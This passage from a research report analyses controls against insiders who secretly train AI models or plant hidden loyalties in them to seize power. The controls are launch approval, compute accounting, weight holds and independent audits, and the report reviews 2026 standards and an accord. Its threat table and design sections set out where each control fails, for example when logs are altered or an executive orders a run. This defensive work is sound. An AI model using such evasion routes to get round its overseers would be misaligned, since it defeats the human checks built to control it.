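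| 2. A small team trains a large model in secret | Stops it unless the team deceives the approver | Probably finds it with weeks to spare | Inference, with simulation evidence from Kimpson and colleagues on training declared as serving customers |
| 3. An insider corrupts the data of an approved run | Stops it only if the data changed after approval or the approver spots the change | May find the data, but may well miss a loyalty in the model | Evidence from small models (Souly and colleagues; Lamerton and Roger); inference for the strongest ones |
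| 4. An executive approves or orders the run | Fails unless an independent person must agree | Fails unless an independent person reviews it | Inference, with precedents from corporate fraud |
| 5. Those who run the cluster or its logs take part | Fails if they can change or avoid the check | Works only with a record they cannot alter | Inference |
| 6. Approved compute runs many copies of a model | Can limit the scale but not the purpose | May find a pattern over weeks, too late for a quick attack | Inference, with evidence from Gargiulo and Kulp that power use shows only the kind of work |
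| 7. An insider takes the weights and trains them elsewhere | Cannot stop the training; might stop the copying | Cannot see the training; might find the copying afterwards | Inference |

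## Combining the two controls

Launch-time blocking often fails because an approver misjudges a run, and compute accounting often fails because it finds the run too late. A company that uses both can have an auditor reconsider each approval, and can keep the new model out of use until the auditor finishes. Two strict controls would be expensive, though, so the company has to decide how strict to make each one given the other.

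### Rules before the act and penalties after it

Economists used to treat safety rules and lawsuits as alternatives and recommend whichever was cheaper to run. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson showed in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990) that the two can complement each other when people do not know how much care a court will later demand. Shavell's argument for using both assumes that some offenders cannot pay or escape a lawsuit. Kolstad and colleagues leave out both problems and still find that lawsuits alone can lead to too little care or too much.

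A working paper with the same title, by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), sets out the model. A firm takes a level of precaution x, which costs C(x) and leaves an expected harm of A(x). The best level for society minimises C(x) + A(x). After an accident, a court compares x with its own standard, which is right on average but which the firm cannot predict. If R(x) is the chance that the court finds x too low, the firm minimises

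C(x) + R(x)A(x)

More precaution saves the firm money in two ways. It reduces the expected harm, but the firm saves less than society does because it pays for harm only some of the time. It also makes the firm less likely to be found liable, which saves the firm money without benefiting society. The firm takes too little care if the first gap between its savings and society's is larger, and too much if the second is.

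An honest researcher faces a similar choice when she decides how long to check her training data. Suppose 20 hours is the right amount. After 20 hours of checking, the expected harm from a mistake is equivalent to 10 hours of her time, and another hour of checking would reduce it by one hour. She bears the harm only if auditors decide that she checked too little.

If she thinks the auditors' standard could be anything from 15 to 25 hours, a 21st hour of checking spares her expected harm worth half an hour of her time. It also cuts her chance of being found careless by 10 percentage points, which is worth another hour. Together these are worth more than the hour she spends, so she checks for too long. If the standard could be anything from 0 to 40 hours, the cut in her chance of being found careless is worth only 15 minutes, and she stops before 20 hours.

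In the second case, a launch rule requiring at least 10 hours of checking solves the problem. She now expects the auditors' standard to lie between 10 and 40 hours. At 20 hours, one more hour of checking would save her the equivalent of 40 minutes by reducing expected harm and 20 minutes by lowering her chance of blame. Together, these savings equal the extra hour she would spend, so she stops at exactly 20 hours.

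The rule requires only half the right amount of care because the threat of the audit leads people to take the rest. According to the paper, a rule backed by later penalties should generally be less strict than one used alone. If the audit already makes people too careful, a binding rule makes the outcome worse.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found a gap in the proofs, which treat the average harm from all accidents as if it were the average harm from those that lead to liability. They closed it with what they call a mild additional premise. Damages must equal the harm expected beforehand, and the chance of an accident must not depend on the court's view.

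### What carries over to a developer's own staff

The assumption of uncertainty about the later review fits AI developers well, because researchers cannot know how a reviewer will judge their work next month. The assumption that everyone knows the earlier rule and that the rule always applies also fits, at least if the scheduler enforces it and few people use the override.

The firm in the model wants to avoid accidents and pays in full when a court finds it liable. Neither assumption holds for an insider who trains a secretly loyal AI, because she wants the harmful outcome and no court will judge her after a successful power grab. Kolstad and colleagues also cover the case where there is no chance of a later judgment, and in that case the rule has to be at full strength.

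A developer should therefore have a light launch rule for jobs whose main danger is an honest mistake, and a strict one for jobs that could contribute to a power grab. It can tell which jobs could alter its strongest models, even though it cannot tell plotters from honest researchers. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* gives another reason to use both controls where the harm is severe. It finds that the best policy may combine them when money cannot fully compensate the victims, as with death or serious injury.

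The company also has to decide whether approval protects a researcher from later punishment. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that court errors make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages useful activity. They conclude that meeting a safety standard should sometimes rule out liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty. The company could promise not to punish anyone for the results of a run that matched the approved request. The promise should not cover false statements in the request, and auditors should still examine the run.

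### One combined design

Suppose a developer runs 5,000 jobs a day, and 200 of them either start from its most capable weights or use more than 2,000 GPU-hours. Those 200 need approval, which covers ten related jobs at a time. The other 4,800 start at once and leave a record. An override always triggers a review, and the company holds back new weights from the 200 jobs until it has reconciled the accounts. With made-up but plausible review times, the design costs roughly this much:

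| Part | Delay for researchers | Reviewers' time each day | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for 200 jobs in 20 groups | Two hours a group | 20 hours, if two people each spend half an hour on a group | Google's check on production software; inference for training |
| Logging the other 4,800 jobs | None | Little, unless records disagree | Dean and Larsen's proposed ledger; inference for catching insiders |
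| Overrides, at 2% of the 200 jobs | None at launch | Two hours | Google's practice; inference for training |
| Holding back new weights | An hour, or five days before general use | Depends on how many models enter general use | Inference |

Requiring approval stops the researcher's weekend job. It also improves the later audit, because anyone who gets a run approved under a pretext has to name the exact code, data and starting weights. Auditors can then compare that statement with what the job did.

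The audit of the 4,800 exempt jobs can be limited to whether each one qualified for the exemption. Every hour, a program can check that none of them read the most capable weights or exceeded the limit, and that nobody's exempt jobs add up to a large run. These are exact comparisons, so they should cause far fewer false alarms than a classifier that looks for suspicious behaviour. The checks will miss an insider who uses an exempt job to write poisoned examples for somebody else's approved run, though the log would help investigators trace the examples back to her.

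An override starts the job, but the weights are released only after someone outside the team reviews the run. An insider who misuses the override can therefore finish a training run but not use the model, and an honest engineer can still restart urgent work at night.

The hold on new weights makes a slow audit useful because it delays any irreversible step until the review is over. The hold has to cover the model's output as well as copies saved partway through training, because either could pass on a secret loyalty.

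A model could be released within the company in two steps. First, a program would check the job's code, files and hours against what was approved. This might take an hour, after which the project team could use the model. People would then spend five days examining its training data and test results before it entered general internal use or helped to train another model. A five-day hold would have taken up at most an eighth of the time that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally before announcing it.

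Even a one-hour hold could be a nuisance if it applied after every experiment. Ten 20-minute experiments in a row, each starting from the last one's weights, would take 13 hours and 20 minutes instead of 3 hours and 20 minutes. If the company lets the approved series continue on held weights and checks all of them during a single one-hour hold at the end, the total is 4 hours and 20 minutes.

The closest published precedent for the hold is a rule about incoming data. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models against the most capable states, would require all outside data to stay in a separate staging area until it passes screening. Data that fails goes into quarantine. Nobody appears to have tested the same arrangement on new weights as a defence against insiders.

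The hold may also keep the audit from getting worse without anyone noticing, as the audit of an ordinary ledger can. If auditors fall behind, researchers cannot use their models and will complain the same day. The danger is that managers then tell reviewers to release everything quickly.

A secret loyalty in approved data may still get past the hold if no reviewer notices it. An executive who can order the release of held weights can also defeat the hold, so releasing the weights for general use should require two people, at least one of whom does not answer to that executive.

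### Auditing the launch check

The launch check's own log is weak evidence that the check works, because a job that never went through it leaves no entry there.

Auditors should therefore start with a list of everything that ran on the chips, taken from machine records or the cloud company's usage figures. Every job that needed approval should have a matching decision in the launch check's log. Auditors can then repeat a sample of those decisions and confirm that someone authorised each change to the rule and reviewed each override.

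Auditors can also submit harmless jobs without approval to see whether the check blocks them. If a fault lets through 5% of unapproved jobs at random, 20 tests a week have a 64% chance of revealing it within one week and 98% within four. These tests would miss an exemption added for one person, so auditors also need to read the changes to the rule.

The two controls must not depend on the same record. Suppose the launch check misses 10% of forbidden runs and the review before release misses 20%. If the misses are independent, 2% of forbidden runs get past both. If both controls rely on the same approval database, a false entry there can get a run past both, and the share of forbidden runs missed by both could be as high as 10%.

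Auditors also need copies of the records that the cluster's operators cannot edit. *Baseline Security Controls*, a list from the American research organisation RAND, calls for backup storage that nobody can alter, especially for logs. This prevents changes to an entry after the system has written it, but the entry may have been false from the start, so auditors still need a second source.

Independent records are of little use if the auditors report to the person they are investigating. A head of infrastructure who receives the audit of their own team can delay it, narrow it or explain it away. The head of audit should report to a committee of the board that excludes executives, and only that committee should be able to dismiss them or cut the audit budget. Auditors also need the power to lock weights without asking the cluster team. They should not be able to start training jobs or release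 weights, because they would then be insiders who need oversight themselves.

A chief executive who controls the board could still replace the committee. An outside auditor with its own access to the records makes this harder to do quietly.

### What current standards ask for

RAND asks developers to let only authorised users start or modify model training. The control would stop an employee with no role in training, but not the researcher in the example, because training models is part of her job. RAND does not mention a second approver.

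Thiergart and colleagues come closer to the combined design. Their preliminary draft standard, dated March 2026, builds on a catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It includes dual authorization for actions that each organisation chooses, with emphasis on those involving its most sensitive models. If an action involves the weights, at least one of the two people must hold the highest level of internal clearance. Thiergart and colleagues consider this particularly important because private companies have limited means of vetting their staff. A company could include fine-tuning among these actions, but the draft does not require it.

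The draft reproduces NIST's advice to rotate the duty among staff, which makes collusion harder. It also repeats NIST's caution about requiring two people when "immediate responses are necessary to ensure public and environmental safety". It is probably sensible to require two people to start a training run but only one to stop it or lock its weights. A mistaken stop wastes some compute, but waiting for a second signature could let an altered model escape.

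Another control in the draft resembles a launch check. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run with direct access to the most sensitive weights, and nobody may write code interactively there. Elsewhere on the protected network, AI models can run experiments on code that people have not fully reviewed, in confined environments with limited privileges. The combined design divides strict rules from light ones in much the same way. The staging rule, however, covers data from outside, so a company would have to extend it to training examples that its own staff write.

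The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, takes the opposite approach. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
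3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

None of the four layers requires approval of a training run before it starts. The first, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), requires companies to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment". It lists cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or access systems in unintended ways, but not misuse by the company's own staff. Monitoring for alignment could in principle include a search for secret loyalties, though.

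The Accord is therefore much stronger on auditing than on blocking. Its fourth layer lets auditors report directly to the board, which an audit of executives requires. But the commitments are voluntary, and Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could satisfy all four layers without comparing its training jobs with approvals.

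On 3 December the administration and the six companies set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for each company to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

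### What developers have published

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each described some of their internal controls, but those descriptions don't make clear whether a second person must approve an internal training run, or whether anyone later checks each run against an approval. Google has not described the controls it relies on for the iterative development of machine-learning code, which probably includes much of Google DeepMind's research.

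Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, contributed to the draft by Thiergart and colleagues. According to the acknowledgments, they do not necessarily endorse all of it, and contributing to a standard is not evidence that a company follows it. The plans due by 31 December could show whether any of the three companies intends to approve training runs before they start.
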